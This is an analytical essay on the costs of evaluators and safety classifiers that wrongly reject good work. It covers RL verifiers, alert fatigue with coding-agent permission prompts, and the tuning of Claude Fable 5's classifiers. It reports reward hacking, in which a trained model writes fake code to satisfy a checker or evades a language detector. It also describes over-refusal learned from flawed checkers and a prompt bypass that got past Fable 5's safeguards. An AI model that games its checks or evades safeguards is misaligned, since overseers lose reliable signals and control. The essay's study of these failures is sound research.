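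*TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) measured false rejections during real training on mathematics. Early in training, the usual rule-based checker found no correct attempt for 50% of the problems. Stronger language models rechecked the attempts and lowered the figure to 35%, so the model being trained had solved three in ten of the problems that the checker counted as unsolved. By the end of training, the checker had rejected a correct answer at least once for about half of all the problems. Gupta and Joshi report that, in the same work, the trained model scored 51.8 with the original checker and 54.5 when a small second model corrected the checker's false rejections.

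In theory, a checker can make many mistakes and still teach the right lesson. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analyse a simplified model in which errors are random. Let *d* be the share of wrong answers that the checker rejects and *f* its false rejection rate, and let *J* = *d* − *f*. If *w* is the share of the model's answers that are wrong, it changes over time as

d*w*/d*t* = −*η* (*J*/*σ*) *w*²(1 − *w*)²,

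where *η* is the learning rate and *σ* the standard deviation of the rewards. As long as *J* is positive, wrong answers become rarer. At zero the model learns nothing, and below zero it gets worse. A checker that rejects 99% of wrong answers and 60% of correct ones has a *J* of 0.39, so it still teaches in the right direction. But Qwen3-Next, which rejected 96% of correct restaurant recommendations when they came with a long account, would have a *J* of only about 0.03 and would teach very slowly.

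False rejections also slow down the last stage of learning, when nearly all answers are correct. Without false rejections, almost every reward is 1 and *σ* is tiny, so a rare wrong answer gets a very large negative advantage. If the checker keeps rejecting some correct answers at random, *σ* stays large and the wrong answer gets a much smaller negative advantage. Rad and colleagues show that with these false rejections, the share of wrong answers falls as 1/*t* instead of 1/*t*². Making errors 100 times rarer therefore takes about 100 times as long, instead of 10 times.

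Since *J* subtracts both kinds of error equally, this theory gives them equal weight in determining whether a model learns, but experiments suggest that false acceptances are worse. Gupta and Joshi cite programming tests by Rad and colleagues in which *J* was fixed at 0.3. The trained model scored 16.0 when most errors were false rejections and 14.6 when most were false acceptances, compared with 20.8 with an accurate checker.

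When a checker's errors are random, false rejections and false acceptances can have similar effects on training. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) trained models on programming tasks with different combinations of the two error rates. The best score was 0.896 when the checker rejected half of the correct programs and accepted 5% of the wrong ones, and 0.878 with those rates reversed. Most combinations were run only once, and according to the paper, the differences do not establish that one error is generally better to avoid than the other.

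Much larger differences appear when the errors follow a pattern that the model can learn. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained two small models on sums with decimals. With an accurate checker, the models went from about 20% correct to 90%. The researchers then added flaws to the checker. When it rejected correct answers that used a common way of formatting equations, the models stopped using that format and took longer to reach almost the same accuracy.

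False acceptances did lasting damage. When the checker accepted answers that were only close to correct, nearly every attempt earned a reward by about step 50, and progress stalled. When it accepted any answer containing the word "python", one model began writing fake code with a made-up result. According to Gupta and Joshi, its accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% after normal training. A model can increase its reward by producing more of whatever the checker wrongly accepts, but after a false rejection it can gain reward only by finding a correct answer that passes.

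Egashira and colleagues point out that a model's accuracy in a subject can't improve if the checker rejects every answer in it, because the model gets no training signal there. A model trained with the GPT-6 Astra checkers that rejected every solution in Yin and colleagues' tests would likewise learn nothing about those tasks, however long the training lasted.

These results partly support OpenAI's tolerance of over-sensitive checks. If all that matters is whether answers end up correct, a strict checker is usually safer, as long as it accepts some correct answers of every important kind. The evidence is narrow, however. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's review that trained a model, 44 used a model from Alibaba's Qwen family, and most of the tasks were mathematical. Any delay a strict checker causes can also become a permanent loss, because developers stop training when the budget runs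 out.

An experiment by Egashira and colleagues also supports OpenAI's warning about caution. They made the checker reject every correct answer written in English. The Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese, and the other model, OLMo, learned to evade the language detector by adding repetitive words. Accuracy recovered in both cases, so by the study's measure the false rejections only delayed learning. But false rejections can leave a model's answers correct while making them much less useful, in this case to an English-speaking user, and a study that records only accuracy will miss this.

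None of these experiments tested whether strict checkers make models too cautious, because a model that declines to do a sum gets no reward. Safety training is different, since a checker may always accept a refusal. If it also rejects some good answers to alarming questions, the model can raise its reward by refusing all such questions. A needless refusal is a bad response, so rewarding it is a false acceptance, which a model can learn to exploit. On this reading, over-refusal results from false rejections and false acceptances together. Making the checker stricter about harmful answers won't fix it, so the checker also has to reject needless refusals.

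## Do people stop heeding an evaluator that is often wrong?

People who work with a faulty evaluator adapt to it, as a model in training does. When most of its rejections turn out to be mistaken, people start to dismiss rejections without looking at them. Hospital researchers call this alert fatigue, a decline in attention to warnings that come often and seldom matter. It is a safety problem because people also dismiss the deserved warnings, which look the same as the mistaken ones.

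Each dismissal can be reasonable by itself. Let *q* be the precision of an evaluator's rejections, *c* the cost of checking one, and *S* the saving when a rejection turns out to be deserved. Checking is worthwhile only if

*q* × *S* > *c*.

Suppose checking a rejection takes ten minutes and catching a real fault saves two hours. Checking every rejection then saves time overall only if more than 1 in 12 (about 8%) are deserved. In the earlier calculation for rare faults, 17% of rejections were deserved when 1 action in 1,000 was bad, and 2% when 1 in 10,000 was. In the second case, an engineer would save time by dismissing every rejection, but would miss every fault the evaluator found.

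If a missed fault takes the engineer two hours to repair but loses the company a week of sales, the company would want the engineer to check rejections that the engineer has good reason to skip.

### Experiments with false alarms

People usually check fewer alarms as false ones become more common, rather than switching from checking everything to checking nothing at a fixed point. In *The Cry-Wolf Phenomenon* (Bliss, 1993), 138 students worked on a main task while alarms went off, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were true. About 90% of the students matched their response rate to the share of alarms they expected to be true. The other 10% or so responded to all of the alarms or none.

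This habit, known as probability matching, can cause a strict evaluator to stop fewer bad changes than a lax one. In the earlier example of 1,000 code changes, the evaluator rejects 32 bad changes and 48 good ones, a precision of 40%. If engineers heed 40% of the rejections, chosen at random, they stop about 13 bad changes. A laxer evaluator that rejects only 24 bad changes and 10 good ones has a precision of about 71%. If engineers heed 71% of its rejections, also chosen at random, they stop about 17 bad changes. The laxer evaluator loses this advantage if engineers can tell at a glance which rejections are deserved.

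People who have the time and information to check alarms may keep catching real problems. In *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023), 52 volunteers played junior security analysts. Each alarm concerned an account with logins from two cities too far apart to travel between in the time, and the volunteer either passed it to a senior analyst or dismissed it. In one group, half of the alarms were false, and in the other, 86% were.

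The group with more false alarms took about 40% longer, a median of 18.8 minutes against 13.4. But the median volunteer in both groups passed on about 85% of the true alarms, and the difference in detection was not significant. The averages were 78% with fewer false alarms and 69% with more, so there may be an effect that the study was too small to detect. The share of passed-on alarms that were true fell from 80% to 33%, but much of that drop arose because the group with more false alarms saw 43 of them and only seven true ones. Both groups judged about three-quarters of all alarms correctly.

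These volunteers worked for under an hour with no other tasks, and they had a guide that explained how to recognise a false alarm. An engineer with a deadline has neither advantage. The paper also cites earlier experiments in which operators who could not verify alarms tended to obey all of them or ignore all of them. An evaluator that rejects work without giving checkable reasons encourages the same behaviour.

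### Drug alerts in hospitals

Much of the evidence from daily work comes from hospitals, where software warns doctors that a prescription may be dangerous. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) reviews 44 studies of warnings about drugs that interact. Clinicians overrode 79.8% of the warnings on average, and between 55.4% and 95.7% in individual studies. This paper has not yet passed peer review, but an older review of 23 studies covering several kinds of alert, *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, found a similar range of override rates, from 46.2% to 96.2%.

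These rates do not measure how much protection patients lost, because overriding a mistaken alert is the right response. To estimate that loss, someone has to judge which overrides were appropriate. In the older review, the share that experts considered appropriate ranged from 29.4% to 100%. O'Sullivan and colleagues report rates of inappropriate overrides from 3.2% to more than 90%. Averaging these figures would mean little, since the studies cover different drugs and kinds of alert. Only five of the 44 studies in the newer review examined patient outcomes.

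*Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* examined 382 alerts about 20 drugs and found that only 28, or 7.3%, were clinically relevant. A doctor who dismissed them all would have been right more than 90% of the time. The researchers had picked drugs whose alerts doctors often overrode, expecting those alerts to be less relevant, so the share of relevant alerts was probably higher across all drugs.

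*Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* sampled 496 overrides of drug warnings by the 62 clinicians who overrode most often, at practices that had already screened out many unimportant ones. Reviewers judged 68.2% of the overrides appropriate. The rest exposed patients to risks such as heart damage, sharp falls in blood pressure and serotonin syndrome, a dangerous reaction to certain drug combinations. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* describes how clinicians can come to override alerts automatically, including ones that could prevent harm.

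But a high override rate is weak evidence of fatigue. Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, examined 22 systematic reviews and found only one that defined alert fatigue in a measurable way. They recommend looking for a significant and lasting fall in appropriate responses from an established baseline. In one study they discuss, inappropriate overrides were most common for drug interaction alerts, though these were not the alerts doctors overrode most often. General fatigue would have produced similar override rates for every kind of alert, so the doctors may have underestimated the danger of drug interactions. In that case, explaining the danger more clearly would help more than showing fewer alerts, which could let harmful prescriptions through.

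### Permission prompts in coding agents

In manual mode, Claude Code asks its user for permission before actions such as running a shell command. Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of these prompts. Careful users would also approve most of them, since most of the commands are probably safe. Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval, so they do refuse when they have something substantial to judge. However, a plan also gives them more to disagree with.

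The experiment with 1,053 paid testers provides better evidence, because every tester saw one command that deserved a refusal. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Testers stopped only 13.6% of these commands. They worked in an environment set up for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. The classifier blocked 800 commands that testers approved, while testers refused only six that the classifier allowed.

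Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. This is close to the measure that Ray and colleagues recommend, but it covers a single session, and the testers who reached 50 prompts may have differed from the others, perhaps by working faster.

Fatigue during the session explains only part of the result, because about 83% of testers approved the dangerous command even early on. They may have arrived with a habit of approving prompts, or not understood the command. Showing them fewer prompts might have kept the refusal rate near 17%, which is still very low.

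A permission prompt stops every action of a certain kind to request approval, without indicating that the particular action is dangerous. An evaluator's veto is rarer, usually comes with a reason and takes more effort to override. The experiment therefore gives no reason to expect that people would override 86% of deserved rejections.

People probably learn to respond to an evaluator's rejections much as they learn to respond to prompts. Both interrupt them, and they gradually decide whether such interruptions are worth their attention. A prompt is like a rejection with a precision near zero, and people are likely to treat an evaluator similarly if its precision falls that low. Drug alerts are a closer comparison because each one flags a problem with a prescription, and clinicians override about four in five of them.

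People who approve prompts without reading them closely may still be careful elsewhere in their work. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved at least one kind of action without a close look. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents, or of worrying practices, did this more often than those who did not, perhaps because heavier users hear of more incidents. Warning people about the danger may therefore do little by itself. The respondents were volunteers describing their own behavior, so the share may differ among developers in general.

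### Turning the prompts off

Users can also write rules that let some shell commands run without a prompt. Anthropic reports that 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had done so by June 2026. It also reports that 5% allowed any shell command and another 43% allowed anything run through an interpreter such as Python or Node. Allowing an interpreter is almost as broad as allowing any command, because a Python program can delete files or send data anywhere. It is unclear whether the 5% and 43% are shares of all active users or only of those who wrote rules, so the share of users with such broad rules could be about half or about a quarter.

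62% of users had clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands or used the mode that skips permission checks, and 25% of interactive sessions started in that mode. Some of those sessions may have run on disposable machines, where skipping checks is sensible.

OpenAI has seen the same behaviour with Codex. Besides the users who allowed every command beginning with "python", Trębacz and colleagues found a configuration file that always let Codex start another copy of itself with the checks off. They also report that users approved commands without fully understanding the consequences, from fatigue or lack of expertise.

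Software that turns repeated approvals into a standing rule can make this worse. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. They warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than a stable preference. They also describe an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. Policies that participants wrote themselves blocked less overreach than approving each action or leaving the decision to an automated reviewer. Participants explicitly approved most of the overreaching actions as they came up.

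Some of these exits lead to damage. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that weak review by users contributed to 105. In 80 of the reports, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt had shown a command without making its effect on files clear. For example, "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code the script contains. The reports don't show how often people skip checks without harm, so they can't be used to estimate the risk per session.

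A system with fewer approval prompts can therefore protect people better. Anthropic compared sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety monitoring had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. The comparison is rough because a model graded the harm and the two kinds of session may have involved different users and tasks. It also compares a human reviewer with a classifier, so it does not isolate the effect of a looser threshold.

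### Fewer comments, more of them right

OpenAI designed its code reviewer to avoid this problem. In their account of it, Trębacz and colleagues argue that people bypass a safeguard that is slow or noisy, even if it is technically sound. They accepted that the reviewer would miss somewhat more bugs so that a larger share of its comments would be right. They want each comment's expected benefit to exceed its expected costs, which means that the following sum should be positive:

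P(correct) × C(saved) − C(verification) − P(incorrect) × C(false alarm).

C(saved) is the cost of the problem that the comment would prevent, C(verification) is the developer's effort in checking it, and C(false alarm) is the damage done by a wrong comment. Writing *p* for the probability that the comment is correct, and *S*, *V* and *F* for the three costs, the comment is worth showing when

*p* > (*V* + *F*) / (*S* + *F*).

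If a real bug wastes 120 minutes, checking a warning takes 10, and a false alarm does harm equal to another 20 lost minutes, the reviewer should report a possible bug when it is more than 21% sure. If checking takes an hour, that threshold rises to 57%.

When *V* is zero, this is the earlier rule for rejecting work, with *F* in place of *R* and *S* in place of *A*. The extra term matters because the developer has to check correct comments too. A comment that is certain to be right, such as one pointing out a typo in somebody's private notebook, may still not be worth showing.

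Alert fatigue belongs in *F*, since every wrong comment makes the developer a little less likely to read the next. OpenAI gives no values for these quantities, and alert fatigue would be hard to measure because the harm comes later, when the developer skips a correct comment. *F* is also larger for an evaluator with a veto, because someone whose good work is rejected can't ignore the mistake and carry on. The formula then requires the evaluator to be more certain before it objects.

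Inside OpenAI, authors changed their code after 52.7% of the reviewer's comments, and the figure was 46% for changes written entirely by Codex. More than 80% of reactions to comments were positive. These numbers suggest that developers still read the reviewer's comments, but they don't measure how often those comments are correct, because a developer may change code to satisfy a mistaken comment or dismiss a correct one. In a talk about the reviewer, Trębacz recalled several comments that had seemed wrong until an hour of investigation showed they were right.

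People can also trust a reviewer too much. According to the same talk, some people at OpenAI have begun to rely on the reviewer to verify code, and may take its approval as proof that the code is safe. Since OpenAI chose to let the reviewer miss more bugs, this trust could mean that nobody looks for some of the bugs it misses.

### Too many flags to read

Even people whose job is to read an evaluator's flags can run out of time. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) describes the language models that check AI output at MagicSchool, which makes teaching tools. These evaluators look for faults such as false claims or mishandled safety concerns, and report them to human analysts without blocking any output. Over six months, they reported 140,000 failures in 2.5 million evaluations, and a second model did not confirm 94% of those failures. After a vendor upgraded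 the model behind the factual-accuracy evaluator, the evaluator's pass rate fell from 97% to 11% in a day, and it took the team time to confirm that the company's products had not got worse.

Rohlfs and colleagues conclude that when real failures are rare, a false alarm rate as low as 1% overwhelms the analysts. They offer this as a general lesson and did not measure that exact rate, but the arithmetic supports it. An evaluator that wrongly flags 1% of good responses produces 10,000 false flags per million good responses. MagicSchool runs 21 evaluators, each looking for a different fault. If each had a 1% false alarm rate and their errors were independent, together they would wrongly flag about 19% of good responses.

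On a test set of 2,482 invented cases, the original evaluators raised 4,002 flags, of which 24 (0.6%) were correct. The team then changed some of the models, told the evaluators to flag only clear and serious faults, and usually required several runs to agree. The new versions raised 88 flags, of which 43 (48.9%) were correct, so analysts could find more real faults while reading far fewer flags.

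The evaluators also caught all 570 failures in a separate set, but these were deliberately severe and meant to be unmistakable, so the result is only weak evidence of how well the evaluators catch borderline failures. The improvement may be smaller in practice, because the team adjusted the evaluators on the same 2,482 cases and used different methods to check the flags before and after.

### Can people ignore a binding veto?

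People can dismiss a warning, but a veto is meant to stop an action even when they disagree with it. One hospital came close to testing this. According to *Physicians' responses to computerized drug interaction alerts with password overrides*, its doctors could override an alert only by contacting a pharmacist, who explained the danger and gave them a password that changed every day. They still overrode 65.3% of the alerts. Since the pharmacist had explained the danger, the doctors probably overrode the alerts because they disagreed with them, not because they weren't paying attention. The extra step may have prevented some careless overrides, but it did not make the doctors accept alerts they thought were wrong.

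A user of a coding agent can run a blocked command by hand or switch to a mode without the evaluator. Switching modes removes more protection, because every later action also goes unchecked. Suppose a strict classifier stops 90% of the dangerous actions it checks, but a quarter of equally active users turn it off. It then stops 67.5% of dangerous actions across all users. A laxer classifier that stops 80%, and that only 5% of users turn off, would stop 76%.

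Claude Code also suspends the veto automatically, returning to manual approval after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, according to Anthropic. A series of false rejections can therefore return the decision to users, who approve nearly everything. For Codex, Trębacz and colleagues chose instead to end the run after repeated denials, which keeps the protection but leaves the rest of the work undone.

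People don't always override an AI reviewer, even when they easily can. Cloudflare's engineers used their "break glass" override on only 0.6% of merge requests in the first month. But we can't tell what share of the reviewer's blocks they overrode without knowing how many requests it blocked.

An organisation can also block some of the ways around an evaluator. Anthropic lets administrators fix the mode for everyone and add actions that the classifier must never approve. Users then can't change the settings, but they can still switch to another product, as Hugging Face's responders did when hosted models refused to analyse their logs. A veto is hardest to avoid when people have no other tool, which is also when a false rejection does the most damage.

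## What pushes the rejection threshold looser or tighter?

Developers lose money when false rejections drive users to another product, which gives them a reason to loosen their evaluators. Users can also post a screenshot of a needless refusal the same day they get it. Pressure to tighten is less regular, because the harm from a loose threshold is rare, may take months to appear, and falls mostly on people who never used the product, such as the patients of a hospital that criminals attacked with a model's help. Investigators may never learn which model the criminals used.

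Under the earlier rule for rejecting work, if a false acceptance does 1,000 units of harm and a false rejection does 1, the right threshold is about 0.1%. A developer that bears all the harm from false rejections, through lost customers, but only a tenth of the harm from false acceptances would prefer a threshold of about 1%. After a public incident, the same developer may face lawsuits, bad publicity and government action. If another false acceptance would do the developer 10,000 units of harm, it would prefer a threshold of 0.01%, which is ten times too strict.

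Health insurers have the opposite incentive, because a wrong denial mostly harms the patient, and organisations tend to neglect errors that mostly harm other people.

### Fable 5 at launch

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with safeguards it described in its launch announcement as "stricter than would be ideal". It accepted a wide safety margin, blocking requests that were probably harmless, so that it could release the model sooner. In biology and chemistry it went further and sent most requests to the less capable Opus 4.8. The company later estimated that waiting for more precise biology classifiers would have delayed the release by weeks or months.

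Anthropic reported that fallbacks occurred in fewer than 5% of sessions. That figure includes justified blocks and averages across people who do very different work. A novelist might never have seen a fallback, while a biologist would have seen them constantly.

Complaints began immediately. *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts* describes a customer who was blocked after entering only the word "hello!", and quotes an immunologist, Derya Unutmaz, who found that the classifiers flagged the word "cancer". Another user could not get help editing a security architect's CV. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had joined Anthropic the month before, praised the model but called its safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch".

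A different safeguard drew the angriest reaction. When Fable 5 detected requests about building frontier AI models, it gave deliberately weakened answers without telling the user. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. AI researchers and policy experts protested, and within about a day of the launch the company apologised and promised to make the restriction visible. It also warned that users might see more false rejections while it refined its classifiers.

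The hidden safeguard affected far fewer people than the fallbacks did, though the two figures count different things. It caused more anger because it was secret and many of the people it affected were AI researchers with large audiences. A developer that adjusts its thresholds based on the number of complaints will therefore give too much weight to well-connected users and too little to people who quietly give up.

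### The bypass and the export controls

Amazon researchers found prompts that got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities its safeguards should have stopped it from finding. In one case, it also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. On 12 June, after learning of their report, the US government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and the less restricted Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

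Anthropic's tests suggested that the bypass had exposed very little. Several weaker models, including Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same vulnerabilities, and every model tested, even the small Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit. Anthropic concluded that the bypass had reached only into the safety margin and had exposed routine defensive work. The company had an interest in that conclusion, but it named the models, so anyone with access to the Amazon report could repeat the comparison.

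The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July with a new classifier. The classifier blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but it also flagged harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging.

By its own account, Anthropic accepted more false rejections to stop something it considered low-risk. This makes sense because a second similar report could have led to another suspension, and the first had already kept its best public model offline for nearly three weeks. The government's caution was also defensible, since officials could not know whether a method that produced a minor result would produce worse ones. But the classifier became stricter because a bypass had become public, even though there was no known attack.

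When an evaluator blocks the work of someone prominent enough, the incident can also create pressure to loosen the threshold. Hugging Face's blocked log analysis gave critics of strict safeguards such a case in July.

### The August rewrite and later releases

On 7 August, Anthropic announced new biology safeguards for Fable 5, which reduced biology fallbacks by about 85% in its tests. Anthropic acknowledged that it had launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked. Since the launch, it had rewritten the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in detail, consulted experts on the changes and retrained the classifier. Users could now ask Fable 5 to interpret their lab results or explain their symptoms. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still fell back to another model, by then Opus 5.

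Anthropic said it had verified that the new classifier "would still generally trigger" for harmful content and for research that could be used for good or harm. The announcement did not give the share of such requests that the classifier caught before or after the change.

Blocks fell again with the release of Fable 5.1 on 1 September. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported 85% fewer interventions on biology and medical questions and, for some users, roughly 60% fewer per session on cybersecurity. The biology figure probably repeats the one from August, because Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the new model says it has the same biological safeguards as Fable 5. Axios presented the changes as a response to a major complaint from developers. Joseph Perla, founder of a company that routes requests between AI models, told Axios that his users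 wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions.

Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on 9 November, according to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reported that Fable 5.2 produced about 55% fewer blocks than Fable 5.1 in early testing, with cybersecurity blocks down about 60% and biology blocks down about 40%. Anthropic said the safeguards were as robust as before.

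If these percentages can be combined, Fable 5.2 blocks about 16% as many cybersecurity requests as Fable 5 did and about 9% as many biology requests. These are rough estimates, because the tests may have covered different users and products.

### Four ways to get the same drop in blocks

A developer can reduce blocks by loosening the threshold or by improving discrimination, and the number of blocks alone doesn't show which happened. The invented example below starts with 100,000 biology requests, 1,000 of them harmful, and cuts blocks by 85% in three ways. The discrimination score is *d′*, the signal detection theory measure introduced earlier.

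| | Harmful requests blocked (of 1,000) | Harmless requests blocked (of 99,000) | Total blocks | *d′* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 990 | 19,800 | 20,790 | 3.2 |
| Looser threshold only | 878 | 2,240 | 3,118 | 3.2 |
| Better discrimination, same catch rate | 990 | 2,128 | 3,118 | 4.4 |
| Some of each | 970 | 2,148 | 3,118 | 3.9 |

Users would notice almost no difference between the three updates, but the number of harmful requests that get through rises from 10 to 122 with the looser threshold and to 30 with the mixture, while it stays at 10 with better discrimination. The mixture is easy to misreport because a developer can truthfully claim that its classifier has become more accurate, even though it lets through three times as many harmful requests.

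In January 2025 Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, announced that it would loosen its threshold, accepting more missed violations of its rules in exchange for fewer wrongful removals of posts. To judge whether the trade was worthwhile, one would need to know how many posts were wrongly removed before and after the change, and how much prohibited material users saw. Meta can limit the damage from a missed post somewhat by removing it later, but Anthropic can't take back a harmful answer once an attacker has copied it.

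The number of blocked requests can also fall because a developer changes the rule the evaluator enforces. Fable 5.1 lets every user look for vulnerabilities in source code, but it still blocks the same search in compiled programs, where attackers are more likely to need it. A request that counted as bad work under the old rule can therefore count as good work under the new one. If the developer measures false rejections and false acceptances against the new rule, both rates can improve even though the classifier is no better at telling requests apart.

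Finally, the traffic may change. If biologists stop using a model because it blocks them, the number of biology blocks falls without any change to the evaluator. A developer can rule this out by running the old and new classifiers on the same stored requests.

Anthropic's August rewrite probably combined a new rule with better discrimination. A classifier that blocks nearly everything about biology hardly distinguishes a patient's question from a weapon-maker's, so a more detailed rule could improve it a lot. Anthropic's diagram shows a boundary that has moved to allow more requests, and Anthropic writes in the caption that the classifier has also become better at recognising subtle differences. Without catch rates, nobody outside the company can tell how much each change contributed.

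The evidence for Fable 5.1's cybersecurity classifiers is better. In one test, Anthropic used a language model to pick out purely defensive sessions from a sample of two older models' cybersecurity traffic. Fable 5.1 blocked significantly fewer of these sessions than Fable 5, though more than Opus 5. Anthropic had already listed this kind of work, such as fixing known flaws, as benign in the categories it published in July, so the new rule on source code doesn't explain the improvement. In another test, the classifiers "fully saturate" a set of harmful examples, meaning they reach the top of its scale.

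According to the system card, Anthropic also chose "a wider safety margin" because the model was more capable. If the margin is wider than Fable 5's, fewer false rejections on the same kinds of requests would be strong evidence of better discrimination. But the remark follows a comparison with Opus 5, so the card may only mean that the margin is wider than Opus 5's. In that case, it could have narrowed since Fable 5.

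### What a developer would have to publish

To show that a new evaluator is better than the old one at telling good requests from bad, a developer would need to run both on the same requests, judge them by the same rule, and publish the false rejection and false acceptance rates for each. If both rates fell, the new evaluator is better. If false rejections fell but false acceptances rose, the developer would also need to publish the rates at several thresholds. The new evaluator is better if it accepts fewer harmful requests than the old one at the same false rejection rate.

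The harmful examples also need to be difficult. Once an evaluator catches every example in a test, the test can't show further improvement and may not show a decline. If an evaluator catches all 300 harmful examples in a test, its true miss rate could still be about 1%.

Openly harmful requests are a particularly poor test of a narrower safety margin. When the margin is narrower, a jailbreak that gets only slightly past the classifier's usual limit may produce something dangerous instead of a harmless answer. An evaluator could therefore block every openly harmful request before and after an update and still protect less well against a skilled attacker after it. The system card for Fable 5.1 reports separate tests of jailbreak resistance and no evidence of a jailbreak in the most severe category, but a before-and-after comparison would need the same attackers, methods and effort.

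Anthropic has published both kinds of figures for another safeguard, in which Claude assesses each conversation after answering but doesn't block it. According to Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity*, the system identified 78% of the potentially harmful conversations that a more resource-intensive classifier had flagged on Fable 5, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false alarm rate of 1%. Because the comparison is with another classifier, it leaves out any harm that both systems missed, but the August announcement had no equivalent figures.

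Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that the company charges for some requests its classifiers block before the model has written anything, but only in biology, distillation (copying a model by training another on its answers) and frontier AI development. It says it does this to disrupt coordinated attacks and because its false rejection rates are lowest in these areas, though it does not tell users the rates. Since it does not charge for such blocks in cybersecurity, a false rejection there costs the user less and the company slightly more.

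Outsiders can measure false rejections themselves. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement* describes a test that put harmless academic questions to Fable 5, with Opus 4.8 as a control. It warns that Anthropic can retune the classifier without changing the model, so any measured rate may soon be out of date. Outsiders would find false acceptances harder to measure, because they would have to send many harmful requests to a system designed to detect and stop people who do so.

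A developer may have good reason not to publish a full set of examples, since attackers could practice on them, but it could give them to an independent tester. Researchers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested Fable 5's safeguards before and after the June change, and Anthropic reports that they considered both versions extraordinarily strong. An independent tester could also measure the error rates of an update that loosens a classifier.

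### Correction or gradual loss?

These changes arguably corrected settings that were too strict when Fable 5 launched. Anthropic had already said that the classifiers were too broad and that it would narrow them. It chose the initial settings before it had much real traffic, and keeping them once it had better information would have blocked useful work for little benefit. The loosening also helped defenders, because Fable 5.1's classifiers trigger less often on incident response, which hosted models had refused to do for Hugging Face.

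Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, defended the strict launch on similar grounds. The model fell back to Opus about 5% of the time, and he thought the practical alternative was using Opus for everything, not a fallback rate of 1%. He still wanted Anthropic to reduce the rate to 1% and then 0.1%. On this view, a developer can release a capable model early only if it is free to start with a strict threshold and loosen it later.

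Updates can gradually weaken an evaluator even if no single one is reckless, because developers usually compare each new version only with the one before it. Suppose an evaluator misses 1% of harmful requests, and each update raises that rate by a quarter. The first update raises it to 1.25%, a difference that a test with a few hundred examples would be unlikely to detect. After four updates the rate is about 2.4%. Developers could honestly report no measurable decline after each update, while a comparison with the original version would show that the evaluator now misses more than twice as many harmful requests.

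The models are also becoming more capable, which makes each false acceptance more dangerous. When tested on turning known Firefox flaws into working exploits, Mythos 5.1, the same model as Fable 5.1 with fewer safeguards, succeeded in 245 of 250 attempts, compared with 221 for Mythos 5. A threshold that was right for the older model may be too loose for the newer one. False rejections also do more harm as models improve, because a blocked user loses access to a better model. The right threshold therefore depends on which harm grows faster.

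Commercial pressure makes this worry more serious. Axios reported the September changes, along with price cuts and new privacy protections, as part of an effort to keep customers. Many people expected Anthropic to file for a stock market listing that month. The people deciding how much risk to accept could therefore expect a quick reward for accepting more, though that doesn't show that the company loosened its classifiers too far.

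For biology, the evidence favours correction, because the original classifier blocked so much harmless material that blocking could fall a lot without much loss of protection. The evidence also favours correction for defensive cybersecurity work in Fable 5.1, where Anthropic tested both harmless and harmful requests. The case for Fable 5.2 is weaker. Its classifiers block less than half as much as those of a version Anthropic had already loosened, so fewer obvious mistakes were left to remove, and the claim that they are equally robust needs error rates to support it.

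## Can false rejections be cut without letting more bad work through?

To cut false rejections without letting more bad work through, an evaluator has to get better at telling good work from bad, not just raise its threshold for rejection. Each method therefore has to be judged on both kinds of error. Anthropic published both error rates for each stage of Claude Code's command classifier.

### A second look at rejections

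The cautious first stage quickly flags suspicious actions, and the second stage uses the same input to reason about only the flagged actions. Anthropic tested both stages on 10,000 real actions, 52 real "overeager" actions (where the agent went further than its user had authorised), and 1,000 invented attempts to leak data.

| | Harmless actions wrongly blocked | Overeager actions missed | Invented leaks missed |
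|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

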